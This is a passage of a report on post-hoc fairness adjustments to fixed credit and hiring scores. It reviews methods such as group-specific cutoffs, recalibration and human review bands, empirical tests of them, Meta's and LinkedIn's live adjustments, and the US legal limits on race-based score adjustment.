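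Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery. Each group gets a lower and an upper cutoff, and the lender decides as follows:

- decline if S is below the lower cutoff
- approve with probability p_g if S is between the two
- approve if S is above the upper cutoff

The lender sets the cutoffs and probabilities by plotting, for each group, a curve of the share of repayers approved against the share of defaulters approved at every cutoff. By randomising between two cutoffs, it can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on that group's curve. It then picks the point with the lowest expected loss that both groups can reach. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a version in which the lender first chooses the error rates and then constructs a rule to produce them.

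With only five possible scores, the example lender needs a different approval probability at each score near the cutoff. It could match the two groups by approving 88% of group A applicants who score 0.90 and 22% of those who score 0.85. It would then decline 307 people in group A whom it now approves, and approve 325 others with a lower score. This last step would leave the number of group A repayers who get loans unchanged, give loans to 18 more defaulters, and benefit no one in group B.

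Hardt and colleagues accept that cost because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for the group it predicts worst. Using 2003 credit scores, they calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Even if the extra fairness is worth the lost profit, a lender would find it hard to tell an applicant that a lottery decided the outcome.

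### Mapping scores to a common distribution

Instead of using different cutoffs, the lender can convert the scores so that both groups have the same distribution, and then apply one cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a version that replaces each score with the person's percentile within their own group. To keep the original scale, the lender can convert group B's scores to those of group A:

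S′ = F_A⁻¹(F_B(S))

F_B(S) is the share of group B that scores no higher than S, and F_A⁻¹ converts that share to the score at the same percentile in group A. When many people share a score, the lender spreads them across the percentiles that score covers.

Group B applicants who score 0.85 are between the 45th and 65th percentiles of their group. Group A applicants in the same percentile range score 0.90. The conversion therefore raises all 400 of these group B applicants to 0.90, and the lender approves them at its existing cutoff. The decisions and the 60 extra defaults are the same as with a cutoff of 0.85 for group B.

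However, the converted score is no longer calibrated, so someone with a converted score of 0.90 may have an 85% chance of repaying. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates or estimate losses would need the original score for those purposes, or it would undercharge for the risk.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe a variant that equalises selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. A lender could divide applicants into bands by existing debt and adjust decisions so that the groups' approval rates match within each band, without changing the total number of approvals in that band. A gap caused by differences in debt would remain, so the result depends on which differences the lender treats as legitimate.

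### Recalibration by group

Recalibration corrects a score that means different things in different groups. The lender collects scores and outcomes for each group and fits a curve that converts the vendor's score into that group's observed repayment rate. A common form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α_g + β_g × log[S / (1 − S)]

where α_g and β_g are numbers estimated separately for each group. If α_g is 0 and β_g is 1, the score is already accurate and does not change. When β_g is positive, everyone stays in the same order within their group. McConvey and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which fitted a separate logistic regression to each group's scores and fell back towards the pooled result for small groups.

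When a score underrates one group, recalibration can narrow the gap in approval rates at no cost to the lender, because the additional applicants approved are good risks. In the main example, the score is already accurate in both groups, so recalibration would leave the impact ratio at 0.64.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found large calibration errors in diabetes risk scores that ignored race. Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had a true rate close to 2%. In one example, a white patient's estimated risk was 1.9%, but only 1.3% of similar patients had diabetes. At the 1.5% screening cutoff, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have had a screening unlikely to benefit them. Recalibrating the score by group would correct much of this error without moving the cutoff.

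The example lender has outcomes only for scores of 0.90 and 0.95, so it would have to extend the fitted curve down to 0.85, where the decisions would change.

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the share of approved or declined applicants who would repay can differ between groups. At the current cutoff, 71.7% of declined applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 70.4% in group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for equalizing these rates across groups, among both approved and declined applicants, using only calibrated scores and group membership. With three or more groups, an exact solution may not exist.

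### Relabelling near the cutoff

Relabelling changes only the decisions about which the model is least certain. The idea is that bias has most influence on borderline cases. *Post-processing Algorithms*, an online teaching text, describes a version for scores with a cutoff of 0.5. The organisation chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1, and treats a case as borderline if

max(S, 1 − S) ≤ θ

It then accepts every borderline case in the disadvantaged group and rejects every borderline case in the other. Researchers call this reject option classification.

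The text gives an example with ten people, six citizens and four noncitizens. The original rule accepts all six citizens and one noncitizen. With θ = 0.7, the borderline cases are those that score between 0.3 and 0.7. The new rule rejects two of the citizens and accepts two more noncitizens, so the selection rates become 67% for citizens and 75% for noncitizens. Noncitizens now have the higher selection rate, and the number of correct decisions falls from nine to seven.

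The method effectively sets a cutoff of 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for the other. It gives the organisation less control than choosing the two cutoffs separately, because changing θ moves both. If the example lender treated scores of 0.85 and 0.90 as borderline, it would approve 55% of group B and 30% of group A.

The procedure also depends on identifying the disadvantaged group correctly. In tests by McConvey and colleagues, two methods used group size as a sign of disadvantage and directed corrections to groups already doing better. An organisation should use its audit to specify the disadvantaged group rather than letting the method infer it.

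McConvey and colleagues tested another method, which gives each case a bias score and reverses the decision if the score is high enough, subject to a minimum level of accuracy. The organisation needs group labels and outcomes to set it up.

### When the organisation does not know the group

A lender without race data could estimate each applicant's group and use that estimate to choose which cutoff to apply. Suppose its method identifies 70% of group B correctly, wrongly places 5% of group A in group B, and makes these errors equally often at every score. If the lender uses a cutoff of 0.85 for everyone it places in group B, it approves 280 more people from group B and 75 more from group A. The true impact ratio is then 0.88, well short of 1.0.

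The lender would not see this if it checked the result with the same estimates. Among the people it placed in group B, the approval rate would be 59%, compared with 54% for everyone else. It might conclude that it had lowered group B's cutoff too far and raise it again.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) deals with a related problem, in which group labels have been randomly altered to protect privacy. Cutoffs fitted directly to the altered labels do not guarantee equalized odds for the true groups. The paper's correction estimates the true groups' error rates from the original model's decisions, then sets a probability of approval for each combination of original decision and altered label. This works because the organisation knows how often the labels are wrong. Errors in group labels estimated from surnames and addresses are harder to correct, because they vary with income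 and neighbourhood.

If the model takes group membership as an input, the organisation may be able to cancel its direct effect. *CAFP* (2026) proposes running the model once with each value of the group and averaging the results:

S′(x) = ½ × [S(x, a) + S(x, b)]

One method runs the model twice for each person, changing only the group and keeping their other data the same, then averages the two scores. The organisation does not need to know the person's real group. But most US credit and hiring models do not take race or sex as an input, so the method cannot be applied to them. It also leaves in place any effect of race or sex that reaches the score through other inputs.

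### A human review band for everyone

Before researchers used the reject option to correct disparities, it meant sending uncertain cases to a person. An organisation can do this for every group on the same terms:

- approve if S is at or above an upper cutoff
- send to a reviewer if S is between the two cutoffs
- decline if S is below a lower cutoff

The example lender could keep 0.90 as the upper cutoff and send everyone who scores 0.75 or 0.85 to a reviewer, which would be 3,000 people from group A and 800 from group B. Suppose the reviewers look at bank account records and, in both groups, approve 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. The lender would make 2,356 more loans, with 228 more defaults, and its impact ratio would rise to 0.81. A single cutoff of 0.85 would give fewer loans, more defaults and a slightly lower ratio than this.

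The gain comes entirely from the new information. Reviewers who saw only what the model had already used would probably do little better than the score. The reviews earn the lender $98,800 more than approving everyone in the band would, or about $26 per case, so a review that costs more than that loses money unless the lender has to limit defaults.

Human review can also create a new disparity. If bank records are harder to interpret for people with irregular pay, and irregular pay is more common in group B, reviewers may approve fewer good applicants from that group. The lender has to audit the reviewers' decisions as it would a score.

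### When adjusting the score is as good as retraining

Hardt and colleagues proved that group-specific cutoffs can be as good as any fair model trained from scratch if the score equals the true probability of the outcome, given all the inputs and the person's group. Among people in the same group with the same score, the inputs then provide no further information about who will repay. A lender could take any fair rule that uses the original inputs, replace each applicant's inputs with those of a random person who has the same group and score, and still approve the same share of repayers and defaulters in each group. The lender can therefore do equally well using only the score and the group.

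Real scores are only approximations. Hardt and colleagues show that the extra loss from adjusting one is at most

2√2 × d

when the cost of a wrong decision is at most 1. To find d, one compares the shares of people that the real and ideal scores place above each cutoff, separately for each group and outcome, and takes the largest difference. If the shares never differ by more than one percentage point, the extra loss is at most 0.03 per decision.

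A fixed score may be far from this ideal. It may leave out group membership, as most US credit scores do, or lack information that the ideal score would use. The vendor may also share too little of the information the model produces. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which this last problem ruins the adjustment.

In one version of their example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and another input, such as savings, 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no model uses group membership alone and approves everyone in one group. An organisation that sees only the decision and the group cannot tell repayers from defaulters within either group. It can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which makes half of its decisions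 wrong. A rule based on savings would also satisfy equalized odds but would be wrong only 10% of the time.

The adjustment would have worked if the vendor had supplied a probability based on both inputs. An organisation should therefore ask its vendor for the full score, since a pass-or-fail result or a coarse band may lack the information needed for an adjustment. Woodworth and colleagues show that even a probability can lack this information if the developer limited the model to very few inputs, and they conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training.

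Such failures seem to be uncommon with ordinary tabular data. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) evaluated 11,000 models and found that applying group-specific cutoffs to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested. They suggest that modern methods already produce scores close to the true probabilities on such data. The result is less reassuring for a lender whose fixed score is mediocre, because Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of a thousand models for each dataset.

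Even with a good score, the lender has to estimate the cutoffs from a limited number of applicants. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) separates the resulting error into three parts: the score's distance from the true probabilities, chance variation in the sample, and errors in the estimated group statistics. A larger sample reduces the second and third but does not improve a poor score. Hardt and colleagues advise using an adjustment only when better data and inputs are no longer an option.

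### Models built for later adjustment

Some developers now train a model once and leave its balance between fairness and accuracy adjustable. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, designed such a model for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in selection rates, and the software searches for the smallest adjustment t that achieves it. Written as probabilities, the cutoffs are

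½ + t / (2p₁) for group 1, and ½ − t / (2p₀) for group 0

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. When t is 0, both cutoffs are ½, which gives the most accurate decisions. In a population with the example lender's mix of applicants, group B's cutoff would move five times as far as group A's. Group B is a fifth the size, so each extra approval changes its selection rate five times as much.

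Sakata and Fukuchi take the cutoff formula from earlier work and change how the model is trained. They show that loosening the fairness limit improves accuracy more when the people whose decisions change have scores close to the strictest fair cutoff. They therefore train one part of the model to move scores towards that cutoff and another to keep the predictions accurate. On four public datasets, their method balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary post-hoc adjustment and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every new setting.

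YOTO, an earlier approach, feeds the chosen setting into the model as an input. Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a model may need to be about twice as wide as one trained for a single setting, so each prediction takes more computation. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommendation systems. It adds small modules for different levels of fairness, so an operator can switch between levels without retraining.

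These methods cannot help with a model that is already fixed, because the developer has to build in the fairness setting during training. A customer could ask for such a setting when it renews a contract or chooses a new vendor. Sakata and Fukuchi's version still uses each person's group at decision time, so a US lender or employer that bought it might not be able to use the setting lawfully. It also does not yet support equalized odds.

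## What tests of post-hoc adjustment have found

An organisation can always find cutoffs that equalise selection rates among its past applicants. Researchers have tested whether the rates stay close when new people apply, what the organisation loses by adjusting, and whether the adjustment leaves the disadvantaged group better off. Most used stored data, but Meta and LinkedIn have run adjustments in live systems.

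### Early tests on large samples

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested separate cutoffs for residents of lower-income neighbourhoods and everyone else. Using US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021, they trained models to predict who would go two years without falling 90 days behind on a debt. The single cutoff that maximised profit approved 85% of the people in lower-income neighbourhoods who went on to repay, and 91% of such people elsewhere.

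The researchers lowered the cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods until the two rates matched, and left the other cutoff unchanged. They chose the cutoffs using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as a lender would have to. Closing the gap reduced modelled profit by about 0.6%, assuming that one default cancels the gain from four repaid loans. Defaulters whom the model approved rose from 2.3% to 4.1% of the lower-income group.

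The reported benefit to repayers is inconsistent with that cost. Meursault and colleagues say that approved repayers rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of the lower-income group. At four to one, the profit from 9.6 extra repayers per 100 people would exceed the loss from 1.8 extra defaulters, so total profit should have risen. These figures cannot all come from the same calculation, so the 0.6% is only a rough guide for lenders.

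A machine-learning model with separate cutoffs still earned more than an older type of model with a single cutoff. A lender upgrading its model could therefore close the gap and earn more than before, but a lender with a fixed model has no such gain to offset the cost. The people in the data had not applied for a loan, so the researchers assumed that they would repay a new loan as reliably as they repaid their existing debts.

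In the comparison by Cruz and Hardt described earlier, group-specific cutoffs did at least as well as retraining. The models came from 20 training procedures, many of which altered the data or the training itself to reduce disparities. Earlier comparisons had often given such procedures an advantage. Some allowed the retrained model a small gap between groups but required the adjusted model to have none, and some started from models of different quality.

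To compare the models' underlying scores, Cruz and Hardt first undid each model's fairness correction by choosing the group cutoffs that made it most accurate, a step they call "unprocessing". They then applied group-specific cutoffs to the model with the best underlying scores. One of the stronger training methods took about ten times as long to fit as an ordinary model.

The census data contained up to 2.3 million records per task, enough to estimate cutoffs precisely. Adding groups still made the problem harder. When predicting income, the most accurate model's largest gap in error rates was 16 percentage points with only white and Black people included, and 38 points with four racial groups.

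### One tool on eight evaluations

A more recent test used smaller groups and had less consistent results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that sets group-specific cutoffs. They covered reoffending, income, consumer loans, farm business loans, healthcare use, school grades and, twice, law students' bar exam results. Narla adjusted two or three models in each evaluation, for 21 cases in total, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

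| Gap before adjustment | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both law evaluations use the same 18,692 records, so the study has seven independent data sources. Counting those records once changes the top row to 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which evaluation one keeps.

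Very small groups explain four of the five failures in the top row. The reoffending test data included 1,235 people, but only seven were Asian and one was Native American. Changing a single decision could move the Native American selection rate from 0% to 100%. The income test data included 20,000 people, but only five were in one Alaska Native category. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the gap narrowed for all six models in these two evaluations. For one income model, it fell from 30 points to 8, but it had risen to 37 when every group was included.

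That check makes the measurement more reliable, but it tells an organisation nothing about the people in the groups it leaves out.

The fifth failure came from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the school grades. Narla had chosen the cutoffs using the same records that trained the model. The forest had almost memorised those records, so it scored them far more accurately than it scored new students. With those cutoffs, the gap grew from 24 points to 36. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training records and chose the cutoffs on those, the gap fell to less than one point. The same change reversed a failure in the healthcare evaluation.

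For the other two types of model, choosing cutoffs on set-aside records produced smaller improvements than the original design. An organisation with a vendor's model may not be able to choose between these designs. However, its own recent applicants were usually not in the vendor's training data, so it can fit cutoffs to them without the problem of reusing training records.

Where the gap was already below 5 points, the adjustment did little good or harm. The largest increase in the gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in farm business loans. Narla sensibly recommends measuring the gap before applying an adjustment, but four cases from two datasets are too few to establish 5 points as a general threshold.

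### When the ratio improves and everyone does worse

The consumer loan evaluation used records from Lending Club, a US online lending platform, and compared borrowers by income. The models predicted who would default. Before adjustment, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest-income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest-income quarter, although the lowest-income quarter defaulted only 1.4 times as often. After adjustment, the model flagged the lowest-income quarter 0.97 times as often.

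The model reached that ratio by predicting that far more people would default. The share it flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the actual default rate of 20%. A lender that declined everyone flagged would reject about ten times as many low-income borrowers as before, and could still report that it had removed the disparity.

Approval rates differed little between income groups before adjustment. The flag rates imply that the lender would have approved about 96% of the lowest-income quarter and 99% of the highest, for an impact ratio of roughly 0.98.

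Much of the increase in predicted defaults probably came from a change in objective. The original model flagged anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 50%. ThresholdOptimizer instead maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters and the share of repayers that a model classifies correctly. If the estimates are accurate and there is no fairness requirement, balanced accuracy is highest when the model flags everyone whose risk is above the average, which here is 20%.

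Narla acknowledges that the before-and-after comparison changes the objective and the fairness requirement together, and did not run a test to separate their effects. The farm loan results have the same weakness. The predicted default rate there rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, while the actual rate was 5%. The gap in percentage points widened, but the ratio between partnerships and corporations improved from 0.65 to 1.04. Neither change can be attributed to the fairness requirement alone.

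The same problem affects estimates of how much accuracy is lost. One bar exam model lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another lost only 1, although both closed almost the whole gap. Some of the larger loss could have come from the new objective. Before running such a tool, a lender should check what it maximises and compare the number of approvals in each group before and after.

Narla also found that the tool could give different decisions when run twice on the same data, because it chooses at random between cutoffs for some people. Setting the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, made the results repeatable. A lender that did not set the seed might be unable to reproduce a refusal when an applicant challenged it.

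The study has limited relevance to race and sex discrimination in credit or hiring. None of its eight evaluations concerned hiring, and the two on lending compared income bands and types of business. Narla trained all the models with standard settings and did not test any that an organisation was using.

### Six methods under a vendor's restrictions

McConvey and colleagues worked under conditions closer to those of an organisation that cannot change its model. They used 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, to predict which students would complete their programmes. The college's real system came from a vendor, so the researchers built a replica and did not let themselves inspect or retrain it. They tested six adjustments on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

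Advisers at a college that uses such a system contact the students it flags as at risk. A prediction of success can therefore hurt a struggling student, who receives no call. The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students.

| Method | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 91.6% | 75.6% |
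| Relabelling near the cutoff | 92.1% | 71.3% |
| Correction using a substitute model | 95.6% | 75.6% |
| Group cutoffs with a 50% target | 43.6% | 47.0% |

Relabelling and the substitute-model correction both widened the gap. Both methods treated international students as the disadvantaged group because there were fewer of them. The substitute model changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who would not complete their programmes, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, so fewer of them would have heard from an adviser.

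McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time favouring the group with the lower predicted success rate. Relabelling narrowed the gap from 16 points to 8.6, but it also hid more struggling domestic students from advisers. The substitute-model correction changed nobody's prediction, because the researchers had also built its other settings around a minority group. Correctly specifying the disadvantaged group may therefore not be enough to make a method work.

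The group cutoffs came close to equal rates but flagged about half of all students. The researchers thought the college's advisers could realistically handle 8% to 25%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

That result depends on the 50% target, which the researchers chose. The unadjusted model predicted success for about 82% of students overall. Group cutoffs aimed at 82% for both groups would have equalised the rates without adding to the advisers' total workload. The capacity range is also uncertain because the researchers had no flag rates from the real system and used the replica's instead.

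Another method closed a small gap between men and women by predicting success for nearly all students. Among students who did succeed, the gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. But among students who did not succeed, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments like this, which improve the reported measure but leave students with the same errors or worse ones.

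Some methods had almost no effect. Fitting a separate correction to each group's scores changed 23 predictions when the groups were based on age, and none when they were based on gender or residency. The researchers had also planned to test a seventh method, but its published version handles only two groups, and they estimated that using it to compare domestic and international students would take months of computing time.

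### What carries over to credit and hiring

McConvey and colleagues expect their exact error rates to be specific to the replica. They think other organisations that buy models from vendors would also have limited room to act and would need a method to identify who is disadvantaged.

The group-size error could easily happen in hiring. Suppose 800 women and 200 men apply for a job, and 40% of the women and 60% of the men score high enough to pass. A method that favours the smaller group would pass even more men. A lender could make the same mistake in a city where the group with lower approval rates is the majority.

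An adjustment also has to fit the lender's or employer's capacity. A fixed selection target of 50% would be useless to an employer that can interview only 5% of its applicants. The employer should first set the total number of interviews, then look for an adjustment that keeps to it.

The college's task was easier than a lender's in one respect, because it eventually learned whether every student completed the programme, whatever the model had predicted, while a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it declined.

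### Whether borrowers end up better off

In 2018, Liu and colleagues ran experiments with the model of credit score changes described earlier, in which a repaid loan raised the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. With these values, a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, extended the test to more fairness rules and types of model. They simulated 100,000 borrowers, 12% Black and 88% white, from 2003 US credit score data. They trained models with and without each rule, then calculated how the resulting loans would change each group's average score.

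Most of the rules left Black borrowers worse off than no rule. Requiring equal selection rates hurt them most, while white borrowers' results barely changed. Only a rule requiring equal overall error rates did about as well for Black borrowers as the unconstrained model. When the researchers set the gain from repaying equal to the loss from defaulting, requiring equal selection rates still caused an average loss. Three of the other rules produced gains, but smaller than those with no rule.

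Jorgensen and colleagues applied the rules during training, but a post-hoc adjustment that approved the same people would have the same effect on them. The size of the harm depends heavily on the data. Only 34% of the Black borrowers in the main dataset would have repaid, so equalising selection rates meant lending to many people who would default. The results improved when the researchers generated data in which more Black borrowers would repay.

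This helps explain why the Philadelphia Fed's findings were more favourable than theirs. Well over half of the lower-income group in the Fed's data repaid, and the Fed's economists aimed for equal opportunity, not equal selection rates. Their adjustment still exposed more people to default, and they count those people as worse off.

Under these assumptions, the lender with 12,000 applicants would have a fairly low risk of harming borrowers. Approved applicants who score 0.75 would gain about 19 points each on average, and those who score 0.85 would gain about 41, while those who score 0.55 would lose about 26. Liu and colleagues suggest using this kind of estimate to set the limit. A lender would approve more people from the disadvantaged group than would maximise its profit, but stop before reaching those a loan would probably harm.

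Later theoretical work has looked at how lenders and applicants respond. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2022 model in which requiring equal outcomes makes everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms have less reason to invest in accurate predictions. It also describes a 2025 model in which lending policies change who applies, so a fixed fairness rule can have unintended effects years later. These effects are possibilities derived from assumptions about behaviour, and a lender would need its own borrowers' later credit records to know whether they occur in its lending.

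### Why public datasets can mislead

Group-specific cutoffs looked much better in Cruz and Hardt's tests than in Narla's, although both studies predicted income from the same US census survey. Cruz and Hardt used four large racial groups and chose cutoffs on records that the models had not trained on. Narla kept groups with as few as five people in the test data and chose cutoffs on the training records. Once Narla left out the smallest groups, the two studies' results agreed in direction. An organisation that reads only the headline figures could conclude that the method is unreliable.

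Cruz and Hardt avoided two popular datasets that have deeper faults. Other researchers had found measurement errors in the COMPAS reoffending data, as well as inputs that reveal the outcome. German Credit, a standard dataset for testing lending models, has only 1,000 records, which date from 1973 to 1975, and researchers cannot reliably work out each borrower's sex from it.

Even a large, clean dataset may not reflect the conditions of a real decision. The people in the census survey were not applying for credit or a job, and the researchers knew everyone's income. The Lending Club records include only loans that investors funded, so they leave out the declined applicants whom an adjustment would approve.

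Hiring data may also reflect biased past decisions. Sariola and colleagues (2026), whose work Narla cites, resampled hiring data so that each group had the same recorded success rate. Standard measures then suggested parity. But data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications to detect discrimination, still showed a disparity of about 10%. The study changed the training data rather than a model's output, but an employer that checks a post-hoc adjustment against biased records could be misled in the same way.

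Narla also cites a 2019 study in which Friedler and colleagues compared several fairness methods. Their results changed depending on how they split the data into training and test sets, as in the Boston mortgage tests described earlier.

### Adjustments in live systems

Meta adopted an adjustment for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which had accused it of discriminatory advertising. Its system compares the people who have seen an ad with the audience eligible to see it. If one group is seeing the ad too rarely, the system changes the advertiser's bids to win more views from that group, without changing the predictions of who will click. Meta estimates users' race with BISG, the surname-and-address method described earlier.

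Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's adjustment of ad delivery without the company's help. They ran two copies of each ad, each for a day with a $20 budget, and labelled one as a housing ad to switch the adjustment on. The ads were for things such as golf, a hair product and a university, and went to lists of North Carolina voters that they had balanced by race and sex. Half of the 36 pairs measured differences in delivery by race, and half by sex.

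The adjustment did what the settlement required. Meta measures the mismatch between an ad's viewers and its eligible audience as the share of views that would have to move to another group for the two to match. For race, the mismatch was above 10% in all 18 unadjusted ads and below 10% in all 18 adjusted ones. For sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unadjusted ads. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible audience from the adjusted ads, which makes the adjustment look somewhat more accurate than they could verify.

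On average, it also reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. These figures do not depend on the estimate of the eligible audience. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups that the researchers compared saw less of it. As with the Lending Club model, the gap between groups narrowed while every group lost something.

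Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but the adjustment had much less effect on them than on housing ads. Without the adjustment, between 60% and 65% of the people who saw the hair product ad were Black. The share fell to about 43% when the researchers labelled it a housing ad, but only to between 55% and 60% when they labelled it an employment or credit ad. They tested one ad on three audiences, so the result may not hold for all such ads. The settlement sets targets only for housing, and Meta has not published equivalent targets for jobs and credit.

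The settlement's measure has gaps that a lender or employer could reproduce in its own targets. It counts how many times an ad appears, not how many people see it, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also lets Meta miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of larger housing ads. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the biggest 19% of ads could account for 79% of all views. An employer that promised to meet the four-fifths rule in 81% of its jobs could likewise leave out the jobs that attract the most applicants.

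Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. The loss of reach therefore came from how Meta designed the adjustment, and another design could have avoided much of it.

LinkedIn's recruiter search tool ranks candidates and then reorders them so that the mix of men and women near the top reflects the mix among everyone who matches the search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, who worked at LinkedIn, reported in 2019 that in a live test, the reordering nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results without hurting the company's business metrics. LinkedIn then extended it to all users of the tool.

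The LinkedIn result suggests that an adjustment can have very little downside when the model has many similarly ranked candidates to choose from. However, the company's own staff produced the result, and they measured who appeared in the search results. Recruiters still decided whom to contact and hire, so a more balanced list may not have led to more balanced hiring.

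## Which adjustments the law permits

Group-specific cutoffs did well in several tests, but they require the organisation to use each person's group when making decisions. Congress banned such adjustments to employment tests in 1991, and US lenders face a similar ban. Hospitals have more freedom. Adjustments that treat everyone alike are usually lawful, although the Justice Department now objects to them if the motive is racial balance.

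### A government test scored by race

The 1991 ban grew out of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of cognitive, numerical and motor skills that state employment offices used when referring job seekers to employers. Roughly 30 state agencies gave it to about 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

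Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average. To give them a proportionate share of referrals, the offices converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else) and referred people in percentile order. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of a 1989 review for the Labor Department, gives the example of a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327. Both were at the 70th percentile of their groups, so they had equal priority. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group.

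The review included a study of 136 carpenters who were already in work. It compared their test results with their supervisors' ratings.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first row suggests that the test was unfair to Black carpenters, and the second that it was unfair to white ones. This is the conflict between equal opportunity and calibration that researchers rediscovered with machine-learned scores. The sample was small and the pass mark arbitrary, but the National Academies committee thought the unfairness to Black workers mattered more. Test scores correlated at only about 0.30 with job performance, and the resulting errors screened out good Black workers more often than good white ones. The committee recommended keeping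 some form of score adjustment.

Congress decided otherwise in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, while the Labor Department was still considering 1,523 public comments on its proposal to suspend the test for about two years. In a notice reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), the department told state offices to stop scoring by group immediately but let them keep using the test.

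### What the 1991 ban covers

Under section 703(l) of Title VII (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995), an employer selecting or referring people for a job or promotion may not "adjust the scores" of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This wording describes most of the group-based methods in this report: separate cutoffs, mapping scores to a common distribution, recalibration by group and relabelling near the cutoff. Estimating race from names and addresses would not avoid the ban, because the employer would still be adjusting scores by race.

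An employer cannot defend an adjustment by showing that it makes the score more accurate. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, Judge Posner (2001) considered that the law would forbid an employer to add ten points to every Black candidate's score, even if the employer believed Black candidates do the job better than their scores suggest. If a hiring score understates one group's performance, the employer has to replace the score, move the cutoff for everyone or add another measure.

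Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the federal appeals court in Richmond held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two standards were equally demanding. The court based its reasoning on physical differences between the sexes, so the decision offers little help to an employer adjusting scores from a video interview.

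Section 703(l) does not mention age or disability, which have their own statutes. It also leaves "employment related tests" undefined, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers every machine-learned screening score. A score based on games or puzzles looks like a test. A score that a model calculates from a CV is harder to classify, because the applicant completes no task for it. An employer could argue that such a score is closer to a recruiter's opinion, while a rejected applicant could respond that it serves the same purpose as a test score.

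Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment covers any hiring practice, and an applicant can establish a violation by showing that race was one motivating factor among several. An employer that used separate cutoffs by race on a CV score would therefore risk liability even if the score fell outside Title VII's specific ban on race-based cutoffs for employment tests.

This wording is a particular problem for organisations with fixed models. An employer that changes a vendor's output is altering scores, the act the statute describes, while a developer that retrains the model produces a new test.

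### Changing a result after seeing its racial effect

*Ricci v. DeStefano* concerned two promotion exams for New Haven firefighters. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The gap was wider on the lieutenant exam. City rules limited promotions to the top scorers, so the city could not have considered any Black candidate for its vacancies. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

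The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held that an employer can act only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it kept the results. The Court rejected both the city's argument that a good-faith fear of a disparate impact suit was enough and the firefighters' argument that the employer must actually be breaking the law.

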